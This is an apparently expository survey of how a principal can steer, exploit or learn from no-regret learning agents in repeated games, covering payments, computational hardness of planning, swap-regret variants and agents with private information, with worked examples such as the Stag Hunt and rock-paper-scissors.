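The bonus α isn't needed here, because a hunter strictly prefers Stag when the other chooses it. If Hare's payoff were 1 instead of 0.7 in that case, the hunter would be indifferent, and only the bonus would lead it to choose Stag. A larger bonus makes the agents settle faster, but the principal pays it in every round. If R(T) is the largest regret of any of the n agents, the proof sets α to √(4nR(T)/T). The average payment and a measure of how far play is from the target are then both at most 2α. For two hunters and a million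 rounds, this general limit is 0.23, far above what the example needs. Reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

No fixed total budget is enough. Suppose both hunters have settled on Hare. To make Stag attractive to one of them, the principal must offer that hunter more than 0.6 for choosing Stag alone. The hunters can take the money for one round and then return to Hare. With a budget of 100, this can happen at most 166 times, so in a long enough game the hunters choose Hare in almost every round and still have low regret.

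If the target equilibrium is mixed, payments alone may not work, and the principal also has to recommend an action to each agent. With recommendations, it can steer the agents to a wide range of correlated equilibria, including those that arise in persuasion problems.

Games with several stages are harder to steer if the principal sees only the moves that the agents actually make. It may then have to encourage an action by paying for it in situations that seldom arise, and rarer situations require larger payments. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no fixed cap on the payment per round is enough for all such games. Steering is possible if the cap can grow with the number of rounds T, but the average payment then falls only at the rate T^(−1/8).

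### Learning payoffs by paying

The payment rule for one-stage games depends only on the agents' actions. To use it, the principal has to know that the target is an equilibrium but doesn't need to know the exact payoffs. If the target isn't an equilibrium, some agent prefers another action even when everyone else complies, and the principal would have to keep paying that agent in every round.

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) showed that payments can also reveal the agents' payoffs. Yorulmaz and Başar found a faster method and extended it to games with several stages. Suppose a single agent's best action is worth θ more to it than action a. A no-regret agent will mostly play a if the principal offers clearly more than θ for it, and will seldom play it if the offer is clearly less. The principal can therefore search for θ by changing the payment.

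When the payment is close to θ, the agent is almost indifferent and may do anything, so testing a single payment may be inconclusive. Yorulmaz and Başar therefore test two payments at each step, one on each side of the middle of the range where θ might lie. At least one of them is always far enough from θ to give a clear result.

With several agents, the payoff from an action also depends on what the others do. To hold the other agents' actions fixed, the principal pays each of them 2 to play a chosen action, which makes that action better than every alternative by at least 1. In the Stag Hunt, the principal can keep one hunter at Hare while it tests how much the other prefers Hare to Stag. The true difference is 0.6, and the first two payments for Stag are 0.25 and 0.75. At 0.25, the hunter still prefers Hare by 0.35 and seldom chooses Stag, so the principal learns that the difference is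 at least 0.2, after allowing for the hunter's regret. At 0.75, the hunter prefers Stag by only 0.15, so the test may be inconclusive. Each step shortens the range of possible differences by at least a tenth.

For n agents with M possible combinations of actions, reaching an accuracy of ε takes on the order of Mn³/ε² rounds. The number of rounds grows as 1/ε² for both this method and the 2025 one, which is the best possible rate, but the earlier method depends much more heavily on the size of the game. For two agents with two actions each, the formulas differ by a factor of about 1,000, ignoring constants.

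The tests reveal how much each agent gains by changing its own action, but not the part of its payoff that depends only on what the others do. This is enough to find the equilibria. Payments also reveal the size of the agent's gains in money, whereas a principal that only chooses its own actions can at best learn payoffs up to an unknown scale.

An agent could try to defeat these tests by acting as if it had different payoffs. Both papers rule this out by assuming that the principal announces a label, or context, for each test, and that the agent has low regret within each context. The agent starts a new record when it sees a new label, so the record from one test doesn't affect the next, and the agent can't use regret allowed over the rest of the game to mislead the principal in one test. An agent that ignored the labels and kept one record for the whole game might not meet this condition,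 and Yorulmaz and Başar list weakening it as an open problem.

Their full algorithm learns the game while it steers the agents. In a game of a million rounds, it uses about 31,600 for payment tests. In the others, it recommends actions and pays the agents for following them, improving its recommendations as its estimates become more accurate. It aims for the correlated equilibrium that is best for the principal. With T rounds, the shortfall shrinks like T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, and average payments shrink like T^(−1/8), even if the principal sees only the final outcome of each round. Zhang, Farina and colleagues had left open whether a principal that sees only these outcomes could find and reach its best equilibrium, even if it knew the agents' payoffs.

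In simulations of the Stag Hunt, the hunters began to follow the recommendations after only a few updates, but the recommendations took longer to converge on Stag. Yorulmaz and Başar also tested the algorithm on Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards, where payments and the shortfall both fell over 50,000 rounds after an unsettled start. The guarantee of low average payments is weak in practice, because at a rate of T^(−1/8), cutting the average payment to a tenth takes 100 million times as many rounds.

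## Computing the best plan against a known algorithm

A principal that knows both payoff tables and the agent's exact algorithm still has to find a good plan. It can easily check a plan by simulating the agent round by round, but with two actions and 100 rounds there are about 10³⁰ action sequences to choose from. The principal can avoid this search in small games and in zero-sum games. In large general games, under a standard assumption, no fast method always finds a nearly optimal plan.

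### Small games

The running totals that multiplicative weights uses depend on how often the principal has played each of its actions, not on the order. The principal can therefore work backwards from the last round and compute the most it can earn in the remaining rounds for every combination of counts.

In the three-action game of Deng and colleagues, the principal has two actions, so a game of 1,000 rounds has about 500,000 combinations, which a computer can go through almost instantly. With three actions for the principal, there would be about 167 million, and with ten, about 3 × 10²³. For any fixed number of actions, the work grows only as a power of the number of rounds, T, so a proof that planning is hard needs games in which the number of actions grows with T.

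### A tour that the agent follows

Such proofs turn a problem that computer scientists believe to be hard into a game, so that a good plan for the game would solve the problem. They assume that P differs from NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows at most like a power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.

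*Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* gives a proof for an agent that plays Follow the Leader. The proof builds on the problem of deciding whether a network of one-way roads has a tour that visits every town exactly once and returns to its start. In the game, the principal's actions are the roads and the agent's actions are the towns. The principal earns 1 by playing a road out of the agent's current town. This raises the agent's record for the town the road leads to and lowers its record for the current town, so the agent plays the new town in the next round.

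Each town also has a trap, which is an extra action for the agent. The trap's record rises by 0.85 whenever the principal leaves that town. If the principal leaves the same town twice, the trap's record reaches 1.7, which is higher than any other action's. The agent then plays the trap, and the principal earns nothing that round. With n towns and n + 1 rounds, the principal can earn n + 1 if a tour exists and at most n if it doesn't.

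The paper's example has five towns, with roads 1→5, 5→2, 1→2, 2→4, 4→1, 4→3 and 3→1. The tour 1→5→2→4→3→1, followed by any road out of town 1, earns the principal 6 in six rounds. Without the road from 4 to 3, there is no tour, and the principal can earn at most 5.

This proof is limited to Follow the Leader, which is not a no-regret algorithm. Also, the principal's loss from planning badly may be only a single point over the whole game, so a fast method might still come within o(T) of the best plan.

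### A loss in every round

Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, remove both limitations. They prove that, for some constant c > 0, no polynomial-time method can always come within cT of the best plan against an agent that uses multiplicative weights.

The reduction starts from a version of the travelling salesman problem in which every road is worth 1 or 2 and the goal is to find the most valuable tour. The agent uses multiplicative weights, which changes its play slowly, so the principal has to play each road of the tour for k rounds before the agent follows. The principal's total payoff is then about k times the value of the tour. To stop the principal from using one good road over and over, the agent has extra actions that track how often the principal enters and leaves each town. If either count goes well past k,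 the agent switches to the corresponding action, and the principal earns almost nothing for the rest of the game.

In the main construction, the agent starts with a record of earlier payoffs, which a later step of the proof removes. Against this agent, no fast method can guarantee 1,069/1,070 of the best plan's payoff. The loss is proportional to T but small, and the argument does not rule out a fast method that always earns 99.9 per cent of the maximum.

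The result holds even if the number of actions grows as slowly as T^0.01, and for learning rates as low as T^(−0.99). Assos and colleagues left open whether planning is also hard against other algorithms.

### Activating and harvesting

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis answered this question in October 2026 for mean-based agents in general. They also let the principal use mixed strategies. In a one-shot game, mixed strategies make planning easier because linear programming quickly finds the best mixture to commit to, and they might have made it easier here too.

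Their proof starts from the independent set problem. A graph consists of vertices, some of which are joined by edges, and an independent set is a group of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Finding a large one is hard. In the game, the principal has three kinds of action:

- **Setup** lowers the records of all the agent's actions except a neutral one, which stays at 0.
- **Activating** a vertex raises the record of that vertex's rewarding action.
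- **Harvesting** a vertex earns the principal 1 if the agent is playing that vertex's rewarding action, and lowers the action's record by 1.

The agent also has alarm actions, which never earn the principal anything. Each edge has an alarm whose record rises whenever the principal activates either of its endpoints, and harvesting doesn't lower that record. Each vertex also has an alarm, which limits how much the principal can harvest from that vertex.

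Suppose the graph has three vertices, A, B and C, with edges from A to B and from B to C. The largest independent set is A and C. The game lasts 900 rounds, and the agent always plays the action with the best record.

| Step | Record of A | Record of B | Record of C | Alarm A–B | Alarm B–C | Principal's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, 300 rounds | −100 | −100 | −100 | −150 | −150 | 0 |
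| Activate A, 150 rounds | 50 | −100 | −100 | 0 | −150 | 0 |
| Harvest A, 50 rounds | 0 | −100 | −100 | 0 | −150 | 50 |
| Activate C, 150 rounds | 0 | −100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Harvest C, 50 rounds | 0 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If the principal activated B instead of C after harvesting A, B's record would rise to 50, but the alarm on the edge A–B would rise to 150, so the agent would play the alarm and the principal would earn nothing from B. More setup would push the alarm below B's record again, but this would take more than 600 rounds, and only 250 are left at that point.

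A large independent set therefore gives the principal a profitable plan. The proof also needs the converse, that every profitable plan reveals a large independent set. To find one, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis split the game into periods in which the amount of setup grows by half, because old activations matter less as setup accumulates. In each period they look for vertices that the principal has activated often and whose neighbours it has activated much less, and they take the largest set found in any period. The principal can't avoid the alarms by using a mixed strategy. If it activates A and B with probability 1/2 each, both activations still add to the alarm on their shared edge.

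The two directions of the proof don't match exactly, so it needs graphs whose largest independent sets differ greatly in size between the two cases. Irit Dinur and Samuel Safra proved in 2005 that, for some graphs made up of K groups of vertices, it is NP-hard to tell whether there is an independent set of size K or none larger than K/128. If the graph has N vertices and a set of size K exists, the best plan earns at least about KT/(6N). Any plan that earned 30 per cent of that would reveal an independent set of at least about K/120 vertices, which is enough to tell the two cases apart. In these games, no fast method can guarantee even 30 per cent of the best plan's payoff, a much larger loss than in the travelling salesman construction.

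### Which games this covers

The theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, that the number of actions can grow like some power of T (however small), and that the agent's mean-based parameter γ shrinks fast enough. Multiplicative weights and FTRL with a squared penalty meet the last condition at the usual learning rates. The proof also uses very long games, such as one built from a graph with 100 vertices in which, for one choice of parameters, the principal has 201 actions and plays 60 billion rounds.

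These are worst cases, and they depend on exact payoffs. Random noise of up to τ in every payoff could shift each record by up to τT, which might be enough to upset the balance between the rewarding actions and the alarms. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open how much noise the result can withstand.

The result shows only that some games are hard, so it doesn't conflict with the quick calculation of the best free-fall contract. The alarms work because the agent's records hold separate information about every vertex and edge. Under linear contracts, the records depend only on the average share offered so far, and that single number can't encode which of a hundred vertices the principal has activated. Assos and colleagues similarly note that the known methods for auctions, contracts and persuasion all rely on those problems' special structure.

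### Zero-sum games

If the players' payoffs always add up to zero, the Stackelberg value V is the value of the game, the average payoff each side can hold the other to. The principal can then plan one round at a time by simulating the agent to find its current probabilities and playing the action that does best against them. This earns at least V in every round. No plan can earn more than VT plus the agent's regret, so, as Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out, this method comes within that regret of the best plan, and the principal never needs to randomize.

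The per-round gain above V vanishes as T grows, but a smaller total surplus remains. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) traces this surplus to two sources when the agent uses FTRL with a fixed learning rate η.

The passive part comes from actions that the agent has not yet learned to avoid. Suppose the principal plays rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, and the agent has a fourth action, Forfeit, that always loses. The principal chooses Rock, Paper and Scissors with equal probability every round. A multiplicative-weights agent plays Forfeit a quarter of the time at first, then gradually stops. The principal's total gain is about ln(4/3)/η, or 288 when η is 0.001.

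The size of the agent's mistake hardly affects the principal's total surplus, because the agent takes longer to abandon a less harmful action. If Forfeit lowered the agent's payoff by only 0.1 per round, the agent would take ten times as long to abandon it. In general, if k of the agent's m actions are best responses to the principal's mixture, the passive surplus against multiplicative weights approaches ln(m/k)/η. When several mixtures guarantee V, the principal should therefore choose the one that leaves the agent the fewest best responses.

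In ordinary rock-paper-scissors the passive part is zero, because all three actions are equally good against the even mixture and the agent has no bad actions to unlearn. The principal can still profit from the agent's one-round delay. The table shows one cycle against multiplicative weights, with η = 0.1 to make the effect visible.

| Round | Agent's totals (Rock, Paper, Scissors) | Agent's probabilities | Principal plays | Principal's expected payoff |
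|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | Rock | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, −1 | 0.332, 0.367, 0.301 | Scissors | 0.035 |
| 3 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.367, 0.332, 0.301 | Paper | 0.067 |

After round 3 the totals are back at zero and the cycle can start again. The principal earns about η/3 per round, so this active part grows like ηT. The strategy in *No Coin Left Behind* alternates between two mixtures that average to the even one, and the October paper shows that single actions are enough if the principal keeps their frequencies balanced throughout. In matching pennies, the 2024 paper shows that the principal earns about ηT/2 by alternating between its two actions.

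Active surplus requires the agent to have at least two best responses to the principal's mixture, and these must earn different payoffs against some action in it. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that random games usually meet this condition. For games with ten actions on each side, their bound gives a probability of at least about 99 per cent. But the surplus they can guarantee in such games is less than a trillionth of ηT, so the theorem shows how the surplus grows but not that it is large enough to be worth collecting.

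A higher learning rate reduces the passive part and increases the active part. If the principal uses the three-round cycle against the agent with the Forfeit action for a million rounds, the approximate totals are:

| Learning rate η | Passive part | Active part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2,877 | 33 | 2,910 |
| 0.001 | 288 | 333 | 621 |
| 0.01 | 29 | 3,339 | 3,368 |

The agent does best with η of order 1/√T, which limits the total to order √T. In this example, the total is about 0.0006 per round.

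The active part disappears if the agent updates continuously instead of once per round. The 2024 paper proves that the principal's total payoff against multiplicative weights then depends only on its average mixture, so a single constant mixture is optimal. The principal can find this mixture by minimising a convex function. *No Coin Left Behind* corrects the paper's running-time estimate, which left out a factor that grows with T, but the calculation still takes polynomial time.

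### Driving the agent to a chosen state

A principal may also want the agent to play a particular mixed strategy, regardless of the payoffs along the way. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (Zhang, Du and Dong, 2026) studies when this is possible without payments. The agents use FTRL in continuous time, and the target strategy must give every action a positive probability.

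For one agent, they prove that the principal can reach every such target from every such starting point exactly when two conditions hold:

- The principal has a mixture that uses all of its actions and makes the agent indifferent between all of the agent's own.
- The principal's actions can change the differences between the agent's totals in every independent direction.

While the principal plays the neutral mixture, the agent's probabilities don't change. Since the mixture uses every action, the principal can shift it slightly towards or away from any of them, and so push the agent's totals in any direction and back. Together the two conditions imply that the principal needs at least as many actions as the agent. The game built from the graph with vertices A, B and C doesn't meet this requirement, because the principal has seven actions and the agent has nine.

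Rock-paper-scissors meets this condition, and its neutral mixture is the even one. Zhang and colleagues then change one payoff, so that the agent gets 3 instead of 0 when both players choose Scissors. The only neutral mixture is now Rock with probability 2/3 and Scissors with probability 1/3. Because this mixture doesn't include Paper, the principal can add Paper but can't reduce it. Each unit of time the principal spends on Paper lowers the agent's total for Rock by 1.5 relative to the average of its other two totals, and time spent on Rock or Scissors doesn't change that difference. If a multiplicative-weights agent starts with equal probabilities, the principal can therefore never get it to play Rock more than a third of the time.

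With several agents, Zhang and colleagues give only sufficient conditions. One requires the principal to have a mixed strategy that makes every agent indifferent between its actions, whatever the other agents do. The principal can then sometimes control more quantities than it has independent moves. In one example, it has two independent moves but controls three agents with two actions each. The third agent's payoffs depend on what the other two do, so the principal can lead those two around a loop, back to where they started, and leave the third in a new position. A driver similarly moves a car sideways by combining turns with forward and backward motion.

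These results don't cover how much the principal earns on the way, so a game can pass the test and still be hard to plan for. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis cite a case in which control does help with planning. In 2024, Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden gave efficient algorithms for planning against agents that the principal can push a short distance in any direction, as long as the principal's payoff depends almost entirely on what the agent is doing.

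## Which learning algorithm the agent should use

An agent usually has to choose its algorithm before it knows what the principal wants. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* models an agent that knows its own payoffs and commits to an algorithm. The principal sees this algorithm and follows the plan that earns it the most, breaking ties in the agent's favour.

No algorithm is best against every principal, so the paper uses a weaker standard, Pareto-optimality. One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if, in a long game, it earns the agent at least as much per round against every principal and more against some. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it.

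### What an algorithm offers the principal

The table compares four kinds of algorithm by their menus in Conitzer's game. An algorithm's menu is the set of long-run patterns of play that a principal can bring about when the agent uses that algorithm. In this game, the agent earns 1 when it plays Left against Up or Right against Down, and 0 otherwise. The last column gives the agent's payoff when the principal only wants to hurt the agent.

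| Agent's algorithm | What the principal can choose from | Conitzer's principal picks | Agent gets | Against a hostile principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Right | Up or Down against Right | Up | 0 | 0 |
| Left and Right in turn | Up or Down against Left, and separately against Right | Up every time | 1/2 | 0 |
| Right until the first Up, then Left forever | Down against Right, or Up or Down against Left | Down against Right | 1 | 0 |
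| Any no-regret algorithm | Any mixture to which the agent best responds | Even mixture against Right | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The principal can also average the options in each row. The algorithm in the third row works as a threat, because Conitzer's principal earns 2 per round by staying with Down and could earn at most 1 after a single Up. The agent then earns twice what it would with any no-regret algorithm. But a hostile principal would play Up once and Down ever after, which leaves this agent with nothing, so neither this algorithm nor a no-regret one dominates the other.

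The paper also shows which menus are possible. The principal can always repeat one mixture forever, so for each mixture, every menu must contain a pattern that pairs it with some response by the agent. Any closed convex set of patterns that meets this condition is the menu of some algorithm. The proof uses David Blackwell's 1956 theorem on how a player can steer the average of play into a chosen set.

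An agent can therefore always add patterns to its menu. The principal uses a negligible number of opening rounds to signal which extra pattern it wants, and both players then follow a fixed schedule that produces it. If the principal departs from the schedule, the agent returns to its original algorithm. Removing patterns is harder because the remaining patterns must still meet the condition.

### The case for low swap regret

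If the agent has no weakly dominated actions, all no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu. Any such algorithm's menu contains only averages of best-response patterns, which we can show by grouping the rounds by the agent's action, as in the proof of the swap-regret cap.

Conversely, a principal can produce any best-response pattern against any no-regret algorithm by repeating one mixture, adjusted slightly to break ties. The no-swap-regret menu therefore lies inside the menu of every no-regret algorithm. A stricter regret guarantee could not shrink the no-swap-regret menu further. The agent's choice between the Blum–Mansour construction and the newer, quite different algorithms also makes no difference to the principal in a long game.

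This minimal menu is Pareto-optimal. Any rival algorithm with a different menu must offer some pattern that the minimal menu lacks. One can then construct a principal whose payoff combines the agent's own payoff with a liking for the extra pattern, in such proportions that the longer menu leads it to a worse choice for the agent. So every rival does worse against some principal. (The argument assumes that the rival's menu includes the agent's favourite outcome, but adding that outcome to a menu never hurts the agent.)

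Ordinary no-regret learning gives no such assurance. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players choose the same action in every round and use each action a third of the time. The agent averages 0, as it would have with any fixed action, so it has no regret. Its swap regret is 1 per round, because it would have won every round by replacing Rock with Paper, Paper with Scissors, and Scissors with Rock. Suppose the principal earns 1 from each tie and 0 otherwise. If the agent's menu includes this pattern, the principal chooses it and the agent gets 0. If the agent has low swap regret, the principal can do no better than to play, for example, Rock with probability 2/3 and Scissors with probability 1/3. Rock is a best response for the agent, and when the agent plays it, the principal earns 2/3 and the agent 1/3.

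An agent that can drop the all-ties pattern from its menu has no reason to keep it. A no-regret agent never averages less than 0 in this game, so a principal that would have chosen the pattern can't choose anything worse for the agent. The paper builds on this to show that a no-regret algorithm whose menu has finitely many corners is Pareto-optimal exactly when its worst patterns for the agent are the same as those on the no-swap-regret menu.

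FTRL algorithms, including multiplicative weights, fail this test in the three-action contract of Guruganesh and colleagues. The free fall leaves the agent with a payoff of 0 per round, the least a no-regret agent can get, since it could always idle. The agent's swap regret is 1/12 per round, so this pattern of play isn't on the no-swap-regret menu. The agent would do better to use an algorithm whose menu excludes this pattern.

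Most of the proof shows that FTRL's menu has finitely many corners in this game. If it had infinitely many, other corners might lie so close to the free fall that removing that point would leave the menu unchanged. The paper conjectures that the test works for such menus too. The result also holds for all agent payoffs close enough to those in the contract, so it doesn't depend on these exact payoffs. The result does not show that multiplicative weights is dominated in every game. With two actions, for example, multiplicative weights has the same menu as every other no-regret algorithm.

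### Why low swap regret is not the only good choice

The same test shows that infinitely many algorithms are Pareto-optimal. An agent can start with a no-swap-regret algorithm and add any patterns that leave it with no regret and more than its worst-case payoff.

In the ten-action contract where both sides gained, the free fall leaves the agent above its worst case of 0, so the agent can add this pattern to its menu and remain Pareto-optimal. Whether it gains by doing so depends on which static contract the principal would otherwise have offered, and therefore on which principal the agent expects to meet. This is also why the algorithm that dominates FTRL is often not a no-swap-regret one. It can drop the harmful patterns on FTRL's menu and keep the profitable ones.

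Pareto-optimality alone is a weak reason to choose an algorithm. An agent that ignores the principal and always plays its action from the outcome it likes best is also Pareto-optimal, but a hostile principal can hold its payoff far below what a no-regret algorithm would earn. However, no high-regret algorithm dominates a no-regret one, so an agent that insists on no regret isn't missing an algorithm that is better in every case.

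The other player may also be a learner rather than a planner. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) find that a player facing a no-swap-regret learner can often gain a lot by no longer keeping its own swap regret low. This is true of almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium (an equilibrium in which nobody randomises).

Low swap regret protects a player from being steered by a principal, but it can also prevent the player from steering others. Suppose an inspector decides each round whether to check a firm that may cheat. The firm gets 0 if it complies, gains 1 if it cheats undetected and loses 1 if it is caught. The inspector loses 1 if it checks a compliant firm, 2 if it catches cheating and 4 if it misses cheating. If both players have low swap regret, play settles on the game's only correlated equilibrium, in which the inspector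 checks half the time, the firm cheats a third of the time, and the inspector loses an average of 4/3 per round. If the inspector instead commits to checking slightly more than half the time, the firm learns to comply and the inspector loses only about 1/2 per round.

### Using what the agent believes

An agent often has some idea of what the principal wants. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) assumes that the principal is one of k types and that the agent knows the probability αᵢ of each type i. It shows how to compute the best no-regret algorithm for these beliefs.

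The agent assigns each type a pattern φᵢ. Let w be the agent's payoff, uᵢ the payoff of a principal of type i, and Vᵢ that principal's Stackelberg value. The agent maximises

Σᵢ αᵢ w(φᵢ)

subject to three conditions for every type i:

- φᵢ leaves the agent with no regret.
- uᵢ(φᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(φⱼ) for every other type j, so the principal chooses the pattern meant for it.
- uᵢ(φᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ, because the principal can always get its Stackelberg value from a no-regret agent.

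This is a linear program. With ten types and ten actions on each side, it has 1,000 variables, which a computer handles easily. The agent then offers the k patterns and switches to a no-swap-regret algorithm if the principal departs from them. Even if the agent's beliefs are wrong, it still has no regret.

The gain can be large even when the agent is certain about the principal. In the following game, based on an example in the paper, the principal's payoff comes first.

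| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 0, 7.1 | 3, 7 |
| Bottom | 1, 3 | 1, 2.1 | 0, 1 |

Right always earns the agent less than Mid, so an agent that best responds never plays it. The principal's best commitment is then Bottom, which earns the principal 1 and the agent 3. But the agent can offer to alternate between playing Right against Top and Left against Bottom, which earns the principal an average of 2 per round and the agent 5. The agent has no regret, because the best fixed action against this sequence, Mid, would have earned it 4.6. Playing Right instead of Mid half the time gives it a swap regret of only 0.05 per round, and the arrangement earns it 2 more per round than best responding would.

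An agent willing to accept regret could also use threats like the one in Conitzer's game, but the best such algorithm is harder to find. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give a method that comes within ε of the best expected payoff, but it is fast only if the game is small or there are few types. The problem is hard because a threat has to be feasible, and they prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether an agent can hold every type of principal down to a given list of payoffs.

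An agent that cares only about its payoff against the worst type can avoid this problem. It starts with the highest conceivable payoff as its target. For each type, it finds and offers the pattern that the type likes best among those that meet the target. It then tries to play so that no type can average more in any other way. If it has no action that achieves this in some round, the target was too high, so it lowers the target by ε and starts again. Each round takes only polynomial time. The agent ends up within ε of the best possible guarantee without having to compute it, because the principal's play reveals when a target is out of reach.

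### Private information that changes every round

Low swap regret is not enough when the agent has private information, as the buyer in the auctions did. In a Bayesian game, the agent's type is drawn at random each round, and only the agent sees it. Mansour and colleagues show that a principal can exceed the Stackelberg value even against an agent that runs a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each type. The only upper limit they prove is what the principal could earn if it also saw the type each round. In the auction with values of 1/4, 1/2 and 1, that limit is the entire welfare of 1/2 per round, twice the revenue from the best fixed price.

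The agent therefore also has to consider swaps that involve several types at once. Let xₜ list the probabilities that the agent gives each action at each type in round t, and let rₜ list the corresponding payoffs, weighted by how likely each type is. Linear swap regret is

max over M of Σₜ ( ⟨rₜ, M xₜ⟩ − ⟨rₜ, xₜ⟩ ),

where M is any linear map that turns every possible strategy into another possible strategy. One such map is "when the value is high, bid as I did when it was low", the comparison that protected the buyer of Braverman and colleagues.

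An agent needs low linear swap regret to keep the principal from getting much more than the Stackelberg value. For any algorithm whose linear swap regret grows in proportion to T, Mansour and colleagues construct a game in which the principal's excess over that value also grows in proportion to T. But low linear swap regret isn't sufficient, because they also found, by computer search, a game with only two types and two actions in which the principal beats the Stackelberg value against an agent that has it.

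Allowing more general swaps creates an ambiguity. Suppose a buyer with two possible values accepts an offer with probability 1/2 at each. This could be an even mixture of "always accept" and "never accept", or of "accept only when the value is low" and "accept only when it is high". A rule that replaces "always accept" with something else changes the first mixture but not the second, although the buyer behaves the same way in both. Polytope swap regret, also from Mansour and colleagues, resolves this by splitting each round's strategy in whatever way makes the agent's total regret smallest. If the agent keeps this regret low, the principal can get no more than the Stackelberg value. However, their algorithm treats every complete plan, which specifies an action for each type, as a separate action, and with ten types and ten actions there are ten billion plans.

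*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* gets around this by splitting up the record of the whole game instead of each round. Let yₜ be the principal's strategy in round t. The record is

φ = (1/T) Σₜ xₜ ⊗ yₜ,

a table that multiplies each entry of the agent's strategy by each entry of the principal's and averages the products over time. One can usually write φ in many ways as an average of fixed pairs (xₖ, yₖ) with weights λₖ. The profile swap regret per round is

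min over all such ways of Σₖ λₖ ( maxₓ w(x, yₖ) − w(xₖ, yₖ) ).

If the agent's profile swap regret is zero, the average payoffs are the same as if the game had been split into stretches, with the principal playing a fixed strategy in each and the agent best responding to it. The principal earns at most the Stackelberg value in each stretch, so its overall average is also at most that value. The paper proves that low profile swap regret is necessary and sufficient to limit the principal in this way, and that the algorithms that achieve it are Pareto-optimal. These results also cover extensive-form games, in which players move several times in sequence, as in poker or bargaining.

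Computing the profile swap regret of a given record is NP-hard, even in Bayesian games, but the paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that keeps total profile swap regret to order √T. The algorithm steers φ towards the set of records with no profile swap regret, without having to decide exactly whether a record belongs to that set. In a game whose strategies have d dimensions, the principal can gain at most order √(dT) over the whole game.

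| What the agent keeps low | Is the principal held to the Stackelberg value? | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Swap regret for each type separately | Not always | Fast |
| Linear swap regret | Not always | Fast |
| Polytope swap regret | Yes | Known method grows exponentially with the number of types |
| Profile swap regret | Yes | Fast, if the agent sees the principal's strategy |

The condition in the last row matters in practice because an agent that sees only what its own strategies would have earned, and not what the principal did, needs low polytope swap regret to be safe in general. Researchers suspect that no efficient algorithm can guarantee that.

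### Private information that lasts

All these guarantees assume either that the principal knows the agent's payoffs or that the agent draws a new type at random every round. But a firm that bids on the same platform for years may have a private value that hardly changes. Okumura (2026) shows in *Robust Learning with Private Information* that in such cases a principal can take essentially the whole surplus from any no-regret agent, including one with low swap regret.

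Suppose a buyer's value for an item is 0.2 with probability 0.6 and 0.4 with probability 0.4, and stays the same throughout the game. A seller that posts one price forever does best at 0.2, which every buyer accepts. The high-value buyer then keeps 0.2 per round.

A seller that adapts can start with a price of 0.3. At that price, the low-value buyer adds 0.1 to its regret whenever it buys, and the high-value buyer adds 0.1 whenever it declines. The buyer can't count on making up for this later, because the seller might set every future price exactly at the buyer's value, leaving it nothing to gain. A no-regret buyer must therefore choose correctly in most of these rounds, so a trial period that takes up a vanishing share of the game is enough to reveal its value. After that, the seller charges the low-value buyer 0.19 and the high-value buyer 0.39. Its average revenue rises from 0.20 towards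 0.27, and both kinds of buyer keep only 0.01 per round.

Low swap regret doesn't help the buyer, because it only limits the principal to the Stackelberg value of the game it is playing. Once the seller knows that the buyer's value is 0.4, the Stackelberg value is also 0.4, so the seller can take the buyer's full value.

Several standard algorithms that lack the no-regret guarantee fail as well. Uniform exploration tries every action equally often and then commits to the one with the best average. Successive elimination drops actions one by one as they prove inferior. A seller can wait until a buyer using either algorithm has settled on buying and then raise the price. A buyer that uses uniform exploration would never reconsider, so it could pay more than the item is worth to it. UCB, which always plays the action with the highest plausible payoff, reveals the buyer's type through its early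 choices.

Okumura proposes an algorithm that works in three phases:

1. The agent tries every action equally often, whatever its type, and records the average allocation and payment for each.
2. It runs successive elimination, and keeps checking whether the terms for the action it is playing still match the record from phase 1.
3. If they differ by more than chance can explain, it opts out for the rest of the game.

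The principal learns nothing about the agent's type from its behaviour in phase 1, so it has to set its terms without that information. After that, any noticeable change in the terms ends the relationship. In the long run, a principal that understands the algorithm can do no better than offer the terms that would maximise its revenue in a single round. Each type of agent gets at least what it would get under those terms, so the high-value buyer keeps its 0.2. (The proof requires more actions than types, so this buyer would need a third bid.) If the principal's terms never depend on the agent's behaviour, the agent's total loss from learning is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate.

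The protection becomes tight only after many rounds. In a game of a million rounds, phase 1 tries each action 1,000 times. With the confidence intervals that Okumura defines, the seller could later raise its price by about 0.17 before the agent opted out. Narrowing this margin to 0.01 would take about 280 billion rounds. A simpler version of the algorithm tries each action about 24,000 times in a million rounds and then plays the best one. This reduces the margin to about 0.03, but the loss from learning can grow like T^(2/3).

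The threat to opt out also has drawbacks. It deters only a principal that knows about it, and a platform that changed its terms for innocent reasons would lose the agent permanently. An agent that has opted out would turn down even free items, so its regret can grow in proportion to T. Any algorithm that offers this protection must allow such regret, because a principal that tests for the agent's type can learn it from any no-regret algorithm.

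## Bidding software and language models as learning agents

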